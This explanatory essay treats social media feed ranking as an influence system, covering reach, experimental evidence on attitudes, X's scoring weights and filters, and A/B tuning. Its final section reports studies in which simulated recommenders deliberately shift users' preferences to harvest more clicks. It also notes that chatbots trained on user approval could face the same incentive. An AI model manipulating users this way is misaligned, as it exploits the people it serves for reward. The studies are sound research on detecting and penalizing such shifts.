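# Social media feed ranking as a narrow influence system, and what it implies for AI persuasion

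## What feed ranking is and what it means to call it an influence system

Feed ranking is the process by which software chooses and orders the posts each user of a social media platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok all use it. When someone opens one of these apps, far more posts are available than they will scroll through. The ranking software, or ranker, estimates how likely the person is to like, reply to, reshare, click on or keep watching each post. It combines these estimates into one number using a scoring formula and places the posts with the highest numbers near the top. Companies build rankers to increase these measurable actions, which are usually called engagement.

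The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, with no engagement scoring. In 2023 X offered both kinds of feed under separate tabs, "Following" and "For you", and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used that choice to compare them. The algorithmic tab was the default, and 76% of the American users in the trial were already on it. Unlike the chronological tab, it reordered posts from accounts the user followed, hid some of them, and added posts from accounts the user had never followed. The additions matter for any argument about influence because they remove the limit that the user's choice of accounts would otherwise set on what can appear. A chronological feed has a slant too, since it favours whoever posts most often, so a trial that switches people from one feed to the other compares two ways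 of selecting posts, neither of them neutral.

A ranker is a narrow system, meaning an AI system built for one task, with no general ability across tasks. It cannot write a post, answer a question or plan a campaign. Influence here means any change in what a person attends to, believes or does that is caused by what the system shows. Persuasion is influence that works by presenting a message meant to change a belief or choice. A ranker writes no messages, though it may show people many persuasive ones that others wrote. By contrast, the conversational AI systems that researchers now test as persuaders write the messages themselves.

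### Reach

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September 2026. That number also covers Messenger and WhatsApp (KSAT, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026), which are mainly messaging services, so it includes people who use only WhatsApp and overstates the audience for ranked feeds. Even after a large deduction for this, Meta's ranking systems alone plausibly order posts for billions of people, and the figure leaves out YouTube, TikTok and X.

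The best recent figures on news use come from the United States, where the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 adults in late August 2026. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports that 59% of them get news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% in 2020. The table below compares Pew's news figures with an earlier Pew count of who uses each platform at all, reported in PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026).

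| Platform | US adults who ever use it | US adults who regularly get news there | Users of the platform who regularly get news there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 84% | 34% | 41% |
| Facebook | 71% | 40% | 57% |
| Instagram | 50% | 23% | 46% |
| TikTok | 37% | 20% | 53% |
| X | 21% | 10% | 57% |

These shares are large, but they show where people see news, not how much of it they see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's own records for its adult American users in the summer of 2020. For the median user, news made up 6.7% of what appeared in the feed and political content 6.9%. A person can truthfully tell a pollster that they regularly get news on Facebook when about one post in fifteen in their feed is news.

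### Attention, beliefs and political power

People who call feeds an influence system may mean that ranking steers attention, that it steers beliefs, or that it gives political power to whoever controls it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, and much of the public argument about feeds goes wrong this way.

Feed ranking almost certainly steers attention, because it decides what appears at the top of the screen. In a Facebook trial, Nyhan and colleagues lowered the position of posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what those users saw, versus 53.7% in a comparison group whose feeds were unchanged. Ranking also keeps people on the platform. Among X users who had been on the chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to the algorithmic feed raised a combined measure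 of engagement. Users still have some control, since those in the Facebook trial who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged with the remaining ones at a higher rate.

The claim about beliefs needs separate evidence, because people can look at a great deal without changing their minds. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the X trial, distinguishes between the two effects. Feed algorithms determine what billions of people see every day, and she considers whether they also shape what people think one of the most important open questions in the social sciences. Critics worried about "echo chambers" commonly blur this distinction by inferring from what users see that Facebook makes them more partisan. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of the posts in the feed from like-minded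 sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. When the researchers cut the like-minded share by about a third for three months, they measured no change in users' attitudes.

Political power requires more than changing people's beliefs. Whoever controls the ranking must be able to choose a direction and push many people that way on matters that affect elections or policy. A ranker that shifted some opinions left and others right at random would change beliefs without giving its owner political power. A political lean in the feed is also weak evidence that anyone intended it. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content in 2023, when Elon Musk owned the company, but they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts after its introduction in 2016, years before he bought it.

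Power does not require changing beliefs, though. An owner who keeps a damaging story out of most feeds gains something politically even if no reader's opinion changes, because fewer people will talk about the story or ask a candidate about it. So neither a trial that finds no change in attitudes nor proof that feeds steer attention is enough to settle the claim about power.

### The puzzle

The evidence about attention is enough to make feed rankers influence systems under the broad definition of influence, but the evidence about beliefs makes them puzzling. The largest experiments come from a project in which university researchers and Meta staff altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users around the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that moved people to a chronological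 feed for three months. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), those people spent much less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less, yet their polarization, knowledge of the election and turnout did not differ detectably from the comparison group's. Another trial in the project removed reshared posts from the feed and also found no detectable change in polarization.

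One might expect a system with this much reach and hold on attention to change political attitudes. The surveys may have found no detectable change because the effects are tiny, take longer than three months to appear, or fall on attitudes the surveys did not measure. We can't choose between these explanations without knowing how large a change could have gone undetected.

### How to read an effect size

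Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 Facebook users to two groups of 1,000. One group keeps the ranked feed and the other gets a chronological feed. Random assignment is meant to make the groups alike in everything except the feed. Comparisons without it can mislead. As Nyhan and colleagues point out, people who already have extreme views are more likely to seek out like-minded content, so a correlation between the two is poor evidence that the content caused the views.

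After some weeks, every participant answers a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks them to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Say one woman gives her own party 70 degrees and the opposing party 20. Her affective polarization, which is how much more warmly she feels toward her own side than toward the other, is 50 degrees. If the average gap is 50 degrees in the group with the ranked feed and 49 in the group with the chronological feed, the effect of the chronological feed is a fall of 1 degree.

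This is an assignment effect, also called an intention-to-treat effect. It is the average difference between the people the lottery assigned to the treatment and those it assigned to the control, whether or not they complied. Some people always drift back to their old setting. In the X trial, about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most of the time or always. If 85% complied in the invented trial, and the chronological feed had no effect on those who ignored it, the fall among those who complied would be about 1.2 degrees (1 divided by 0.85). Assignment effects therefore tend to understate a feed's effect on the people who use it, usually by a modest amount.

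Is 1 degree a lot? That depends on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures the usual spread of an outcome across people. If the gaps in the example have an SD of 25 degrees, then roughly two-thirds of participants fall between 25 and 75, and a fall of 1 degree is 0.04 SD. Researchers convert to SD because their scales differ. The French trial in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which had people deactivate their Facebook accounts, asked for warmth on a scale from 0 to 10, so its raw numbers cannot sit next to American ones. (It found essentially no effect on affective polarization either.)

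The last step is to allow for chance. Another lottery among the same 2,000 people would have produced slightly different groups and a slightly different answer. The confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. With two groups, its half-width is about 1.96 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. Here it is 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 2.2 degrees. The table shows this interval and the one the researchers would get if they recruited ten times as many people and saw the same difference.

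| People per group | Observed effect | 95% confidence interval | The same interval in SD | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −1 degree | −3.2 to +1.2 degrees | −0.13 to +0.05 | No |
| 10,000 | −1 degree | −1.7 to −0.3 degrees | −0.07 to −0.01 | Yes |

The feed had the same effect in both rows. In the smaller trial the interval includes zero, so the researchers must report "no significant effect", although the data fit a fall of 2 degrees just as well as no fall. If the true effect were 1 degree, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in seven. "No significant effect" therefore means that any effect is probably smaller than the study could reliably detect. That threshold varies between studies, so readers have to check the interval to see how large an effect could have been missed.

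The Facebook experiments were large, so their intervals are narrow. Nyhan and colleagues, with 23,377 participants, state that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on each of eight attitude measures. In the example, 0.12 SD is 3 degrees on the gap between the parties, or enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. A blog analysis by tecunningham (2023) reports that, for affective polarization alone, the three Facebook feed experiments all found effects below 0.03 SD, with intervals of about 0.03 SD on either side. In the example, 0.03 SD is less than 1 degree. The two results are compatible because the 0.12 SD limit has to hold for all eight measures.

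In the X trial, people switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and views on current events, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. On single questions, the same group showed differences such as 5.5 percentage points in the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, so a shift of 0.12 SD may matter more than it sounds. The researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, as on Facebook, but the switched group and its controls totaled only about 1,200 people. An unadjusted comparison of groups that small has a margin of about 0.11 SD. The researchers narrowed the margin by adjusting for each person's earlier answers, but their result should still leave room for considerably larger effects than the Facebook trials did with nearly twenty times as many participants.

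Each of these intervals also estimates the effect of changing the feed for a limited number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. Iyer gives this as one reason for caution about the chronological-feed trial, whose participants still saw posts from friends using ranked feeds. The platform-wide effect, from changing everyone's feed at once, could be larger or smaller. For instance, if ranking leads politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, those posts reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups' averages misses most of that effect.

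## How a feed is scored and ordered

X has published enough of its ranking code for an outsider to follow a post from publication to its place on the screen. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, examined the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and found a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. The software gathers candidate posts, predicts engagement with each one, scores them, and then adjusts and filters the result.

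### Gathering candidates

Scoring every recent post for every user would take too much computation, so the software first selects a smaller set. The documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May describes two main sources for this set. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning component, searches the whole platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

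To run that search, Phoenix turns the user and every post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which it learns from past behaviour. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a larger total means a better match. Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for football and one for politics. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a football post at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a political post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18, so Phoenix would fetch the football post. Real embeddings are longer (256 entries in the small model that X released), and their entries don't have such clear meanings. If no search fetches a stranger's post, that post never gets a score.

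*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, puts the pool of candidate posts at a few thousand. Before scoring, the software drops duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted keywords.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each remaining candidate post, a model uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability that the user will take each action on a list. X's May documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo and following the author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By the blogger's count, the August code predicts about sixty.

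The model learns to make these predictions from records of what users did with earlier posts, not from hand-written rules, which is why Narayanan considers the data much more important than the code. Two different algorithms trained on the same records will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different records.

X's engineers also designed the model to score each post separately, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. X can therefore store the scores for three minutes and reuse them if the user refreshes. But the model doesn't estimate how the fifth post will affect someone's reaction to the sixth, or what that person will want next month.

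### The scoring formula

The formula itself is short:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum includes every action on the list. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and Social Media Today listed the positive ones, including 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same three values beside the parameter names in Twitter's repository.

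Take two posts competing for one user's attention. The model gives Post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives Post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Leaving out every other action, the scores are:

- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425

Post B ranks first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like Post A. The two posts would tie at a reply weight of 1.5, and Post A would rank first at any lower weight. Staff could therefore reverse the order by changing that weight, while the user, the posts and the predictions stayed the same.

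Some early accounts of the 2023 release disagree about that number. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the 13.5 in the other lists. Twitter changed the published file soon after the release, which may explain the difference. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog post from the same period, quotes an interpretation in which likes counted thirty times as much as replies. Those figures probably came from another part of the system, since the formula was not in the code. Narayanan explains that Twitter kept the formula separate because staff adjusted it so often, and had to publish it as an extra.

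X published ranking weights again in August 2026. Social Media Today reported the main ones, citing Business Insider's reading of the code. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, gives the fullest list.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 if user and author follow each other |
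| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Visit to the author's profile | 12, if the user then likes or replies to a post | 0 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copying the link to the post | not listed | 20 |

The August weights for unwelcome actions are much larger: −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that this particular user will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by the like weight of 0.5, is therefore wrong. People rarely report anything, so the report weight has to be large for the prediction to matter. With the August weights, Post A scores 0.10 and Post B 0.17. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will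 report Post B, the post loses 0.234 and its score falls below zero.

A small weight can also matter more than it appears to. X gives predicted viewing time a weight of 0.004 per second. If the predictions enter the formula as plain seconds, thirty seconds of expected viewing would add 0.12, more than Post A earns from likes and replies together, though the blogger warns that X may rescale the predictions first. In 2023 Narayanan saw it as a point in Twitter's favour that the formula apparently left out time spent pausing over a post, since people pause over rubbish they would never share. The formula did reward opening a conversation and staying for two minutes, but X has since moved much further toward viewing time. In October 2026 Musk described new models that predict how long people will view posts and find posts that they read to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes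 X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, X has not disclosed how much those models count relative to the older signals.

### Adjustments, filters and advertisements

X adjusts the weighted sum before sorting posts. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the software compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts. It then multiplies the score of an author's nth post by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, so the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones approach a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a further quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

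These rules can reverse the order the formula produces. Suppose Post B comes from a stranger and is that author's second post in the batch. Its score drops from 0.17 to 0.17 × 0.625 × 0.75, or about 0.08, so Post A, an original post from a friend, now ranks first.

Other rules raise the ranking of certain posts. X can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, which also gives the company data on posts it would otherwise never test. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan cautions that this does not necessarily mean two to four times the audience, because the gain depends on the competing posts and on how users respond.

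Another step accepts some lower-scoring posts for the sake of variety, so that near-identical posts do not fill the screen. The software picks 50 posts to show about 35, because some may fail the final checks for spam, violence and deleted material. Those checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow. Finally, X may reorder the ranked posts so that advertisements appear only next to material it considers safe for brands.

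### How staff choose the weights

The model learns its predictions from data, but people have to set the weights, such as 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Platforms generally choose them using A/B tests. Staff change the weights for a random sample of users, keep the old ones for a similar sample, and compare the two groups after some days or weeks. They usually compare broader outcomes than the actions in the formula, such as total time on the app or the share of users who come back.

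Suppose staff at a platform raise the reply weight by 10% for one million users and keep it the same for another million. Daily use averages 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The 95% confidence interval then extends only about five seconds either side of the estimated difference, so the test can detect a difference of about that size. Five seconds is about 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of the margin of error on the Facebook feed experiments' estimates for affective polarization. If the higher weight increases daily use by nine seconds, or half a percent, the staff keep it and try another change. Twenty such gains would compound to about 10%.

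This outer loop is an optimization process even though no part of the software plans anything. The model that estimates the chance of a reply contains no goal of keeping users for a month, and the staff may not know why the new weight works. But if they keep the changes that raise time spent and discard the rest, the feed moves step by step toward whatever raises time spent, much as a breeder can get faster horses without knowing any physiology. A feed can pass the test by suiting its users better or by changing them, and the test does not show which happened.

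The public evidence that X works this way is indirect, though the weights certainly change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who tracks each release with an AI system, lists successive weights for "not interested": −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10% each and the last is almost exactly 5%, which looks like a person or a tuning program changing the setting in fixed steps. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged. Over the same months the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79, although Mick reads the series as a rising penalty.

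The August code can also sort pairs of posts and viewers into 100 stable groups and withhold a set percentage for experiments, though the default is zero. Musk announced the October models with a chart of "user active seconds", which he said were reaching new highs almost every day. His choice of chart suggests that he watches this measure, but IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified the figures and that they do not show the ranking changes caused the rise. The published weights show the result of X's choices, but mostly not the tests behind them or the changes that staff rejected.

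### Facebook's 2018 weights

Facebook is the best-known case of feed weights having unintended effects. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked internal documents that the new formula gave 1 point to a like, 5 to a reaction emoji or plain reshare, and 30 to a substantial comment or reshare. Multipliers raised or lowered these points depending on the relationship between the two people.

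According to the documents, the company's researchers noticed that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula now rewarded heavily. Political parties in Europe complained that the change pushed them toward attacking their opponents. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported the same year that Facebook had for a time given the angry emoji five times the weight of a like. After Facebook cut that weight to zero in 2020, its data showed that users got less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active.

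The party's figure is its own estimate, and parties have other reasons to go negative. The internal analyses were leaked without the full data. The angry emoji result is more persuasive because Facebook changed one weight and observed what followed.

The Polish example also shows a weakness in the outer loop. A/B tests, like the feed experiments, miss most of any change in what politicians write, because both groups see the politicians' posts. Staff who rely only on these tests could adopt a weight that does well in every test but worsens what people write.

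### Surveys and other statements of preference

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that concluded X's feed treats outrage as interest. One remedy is to ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their clicks. A platform can ask a small sample of users a question such as "Was this post worth your time?", train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add that prediction to the scoring formula. Staff still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to likes and viewing time.

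Surveys can also serve as an outcome in the outer loop. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, Twitter's engineers defended the use of ranking by reporting that users said in surveys they were more satisfied when the best tweets came first. Those users were also more likely to come back. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion and gave no figures. X's August code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, but the reserved slot does not show how the company uses the answers.

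The "not interested" button gives more deliberate feedback than a click but less detail than a survey. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the high weight given to it because people could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they did not want, though he thought platforms should offer clearer controls.

### Language models as rankers

Until recently, engineers at these companies built much of a ranker by hand, choosing which facts about a post and a user the model should consider. But X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model by xAI, Musk's AI company.

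Phoenix predicts a user's next actions from a sequence of their past actions, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. It does not read posts and decide which ones are good, as a chatbot might. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, the May code still uses a sum of 22 weighted actions, tuned by engineers. The transformer replaced the hand-built inputs to the predictions, but people still choose how much each prediction counts.

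X uses AI models to assess what a post contains, in a separate service called Grox that sorts posts into categories and detects spam and policy violations. These labels can affect ranking. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and it describes the label as stopping predicted replies from adding to a post's score. He could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. If the rule is in force, an AI system's judgment of a post's intent can override the engagement model's predictions.

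Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), published in October, announced that Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of in Feed and the short-video feed Reels. Language models combine the text with the thousands of signals Meta already draws from behaviour, and the recommendations change within the same session. Someone who keeps watching videos of arguments can ask for fewer of them. Meta has not said how much a typed request counts when it conflicts with the user's viewing habits, so the new control could have a large effect or almost none.

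### What the platforms publish

According to Narayanan, Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. The release left out the trained models and the data behind them, which the company could not publish without violating users' privacy. Twitter also left out most of the code for detecting posts that break the rules, fearing that people would use it to evade detection. Nobody could use the release to find out why a given user had seen a given tweet.

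On 20 January 2026, X released the code for its new transformer-based system (PPC Land, *X exposes algorithm secrets*, 2026). In May it added a small trained model that outsiders can run, and in August it released the weights and filters. TechCrunch estimated that the August release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X still withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubts that partial releases bring clarity, since outsiders cannot tell what part the Grok model plays in setting priorities.

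Meta publishes much less. Its page *Facebook Feed AI system* describes the ranking in general terms and explains the controls, including a chronological tab without recommendations. The public knows the 2018 weights only because someone leaked them.

Even complete code and weights would not show the feedback between users and the ranker. People respond to what they see, and their responses become the data for the next round of predictions. Narayanan argues that understanding this feedback takes extensive research and experiments. Under Musk, Twitter dismissed the team that worked on algorithmic transparency and almost entirely closed the data access that outside researchers had relied on.

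## Whether the ranker gains by changing its users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users as well as by showing them what they already like. In a World Economic Forum podcast he said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever the system sends later. This is a preference shift, a lasting change in what a user likes or believes caused by what the system showed them.

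As Russell describes it, the algorithm treats each person as a click history, perhaps the last thousand items shown and whether the person clicked on each. People who are easier to predict bring in more clicks. If what people see affects how predictable they are, a system that searches for whatever raises long-run clicks can find sequences of posts that make people more predictable. Each post needs only a tiny effect, because heavy users see hundreds a day. The argument doesn't depend on malice or on software that understands people. Russell thinks the companies probably did not intend this result, but that their profits discourage them from changing it.

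He bases the claim that algorithms have learned to do this on mathematical models. He says the evidence from real platforms is only suggestive because the companies keep the relevant records private. His argument therefore depends on whether real rankers optimize for more than the next click, and on whether people change enough for the ranker to gain.

### The arithmetic of looking ahead

A myopic ranker chooses the post most likely to get a click now, while a ranker with a longer horizon chooses the post that leads to the most total clicks over several steps. The two behave differently only if the current post affects later clicks.

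Suppose a user clicks on broad posts, such as celebrity news, with probability 0.5 and on niche posts, such as those about a single political cause, with probability 0.3. After seeing one niche post, the user clicks on niche posts with probability 0.8 and still clicks on broad posts with probability 0.5. With two posts to show, the ranker has four options.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks on the first | Expected clicks on the second | Total |
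| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad, then broad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Broad, then niche | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Niche, then broad | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Niche, then niche | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Over one step, a broad post gets 0.5 expected clicks and a niche post gets 0.3. A myopic ranker therefore shows broad posts every time, so the user never sees a niche post and never changes. Over two steps, niche posts get 1.1 expected clicks and broad posts get 1.0, but a ranker will choose niche posts only if it counts the second click when choosing the first post. Over ten steps, niche posts get 7.5 expected clicks and broad posts get 5.

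Engineers usually discount later clicks by multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Two niche posts then beat two broad ones if 0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which requires γ to be above two-thirds. A ranker that looked two posts ahead but counted the second click at half value would still choose broad posts.

Myopia only partly protects the user. If a friend shares a niche post, the user's probability jumps to 0.8, and a myopic ranker will show niche posts from then on. It would never give up clicks to cause the shift, but it reinforces the shift once something else causes it.

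### Simulations in which the recommender changes its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for the behaviour Russell describes. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps, and the rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. The test compares a recommender's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, Kasirzadeh and Evans say the recommender exploits user tampering. The two-step ranker above does so, because it would have shown broad posts without the jump to 0.8.

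The paper traces the problem to interests that the recommender cannot observe. In its example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Recommendations can change these hidden interests and so affect later clicks, which count as reward. Training on total reward credits a recommendation equally for clicks gained this way and clicks gained by matching what the person already liked.

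To test whether an algorithm would use this route, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in a rule that seeing the opposing side's articles makes users more likely to click on their own side's. They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

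With left-wing users, the recommender began by showing mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. It then switched to right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session. Those articles got few clicks but hardened the user's views, and the recommender spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For centrist users, it stuck to centrist articles, since nothing it showed could raise their click rate. It followed the same pattern with simulated users it had not been trained on.

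A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a mostly harmless policy would have done about as well. But the similar rewards also suggest that the incentive to tamper was weak, even in a simulation designed to include it, and that a company might lose little by avoiding tampering.

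Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a larger downside. They represented simulated users' preferences as directions on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. Users' choices were more predictable when their preferences were near two other directions, and users drifted toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, versus 5.71 for a myopic one, and it drove users away from their starting tastes into one small region. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

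People's tastes also change without any recommender, so the researchers needed a way to tell harmful shifts from ordinary ones. They asked how much users would have valued the recommended items under their original preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained another long-horizon recommender to score well on both measures as well as on engagement.

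| Recommender | Engagement | Value under original preferences | Value under preferences formed by a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty cut engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalized long-horizon system. The paper calls this a slight loss, but a company that adopts changes for a half-percent gain would not. The paper's more practical contribution is a model that uses records of past recommendations and choices to learn how users' preferences change. In the simulation, it ranked the policies in the right order without access to users' true preferences, so a platform could try something similar on its own data before releasing a new ranker.

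Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports that even a myopic learner can end up acting on long-term incentives. The researchers tested learners in a game where cooperating loses a learner half a point in the current round and earns it one point in the next. They trained each learner only on the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel, regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and made small random changes to the settings. With large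 populations, learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on the current round. The loop had selected learners that were doing well because they had cooperated earlier.

The researchers then built a toy news site where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in similar ones. The outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Once accuracy passed about 60%, the selected recommenders caused more drift than others that were equally accurate. To prevent this, the researchers moved each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the news site. They add that the same incentive can arise wherever training relies on human feedback, which would include chatbots trained on user approval.

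In all three simulations, recommendations change people by design. The results show that common training methods can exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how large the effect is in real users.

### How engagement can rise while preferences stay the same

A ranker can also harm its users without changing them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models users who each have fixed but conflicting preferences. It compares social media to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips or may wish the host would take them away, so the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether to refill it.

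In their model, an impulsive part of the user keeps scrolling whenever a post appeals to it, while a deliberate part weighs each post against other uses of the time. After each post, the deliberate part still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user leaves unless the latest post appeals to the impulsive part, which happens with probability p. Each post is worth v on average while the deliberate part is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. The expected results are:

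posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user stops visiting if the net value falls below zero. The table works this out for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed per visit | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Posts that hold the user's interest for longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
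| Posts that are harder to stop scrolling | 0.80 | 0.667 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Posts that are harder still to stop scrolling | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Staff who measure only visit length would see the same rise, from five posts to seven, in the second and third rows, although users gain in one case and lose most of the benefit in the other. If staff kept making it harder to stop scrolling, visits would lengthen until p reached about 0.71, where the user gets no benefit. Beyond that point, the user would stop using the feed.

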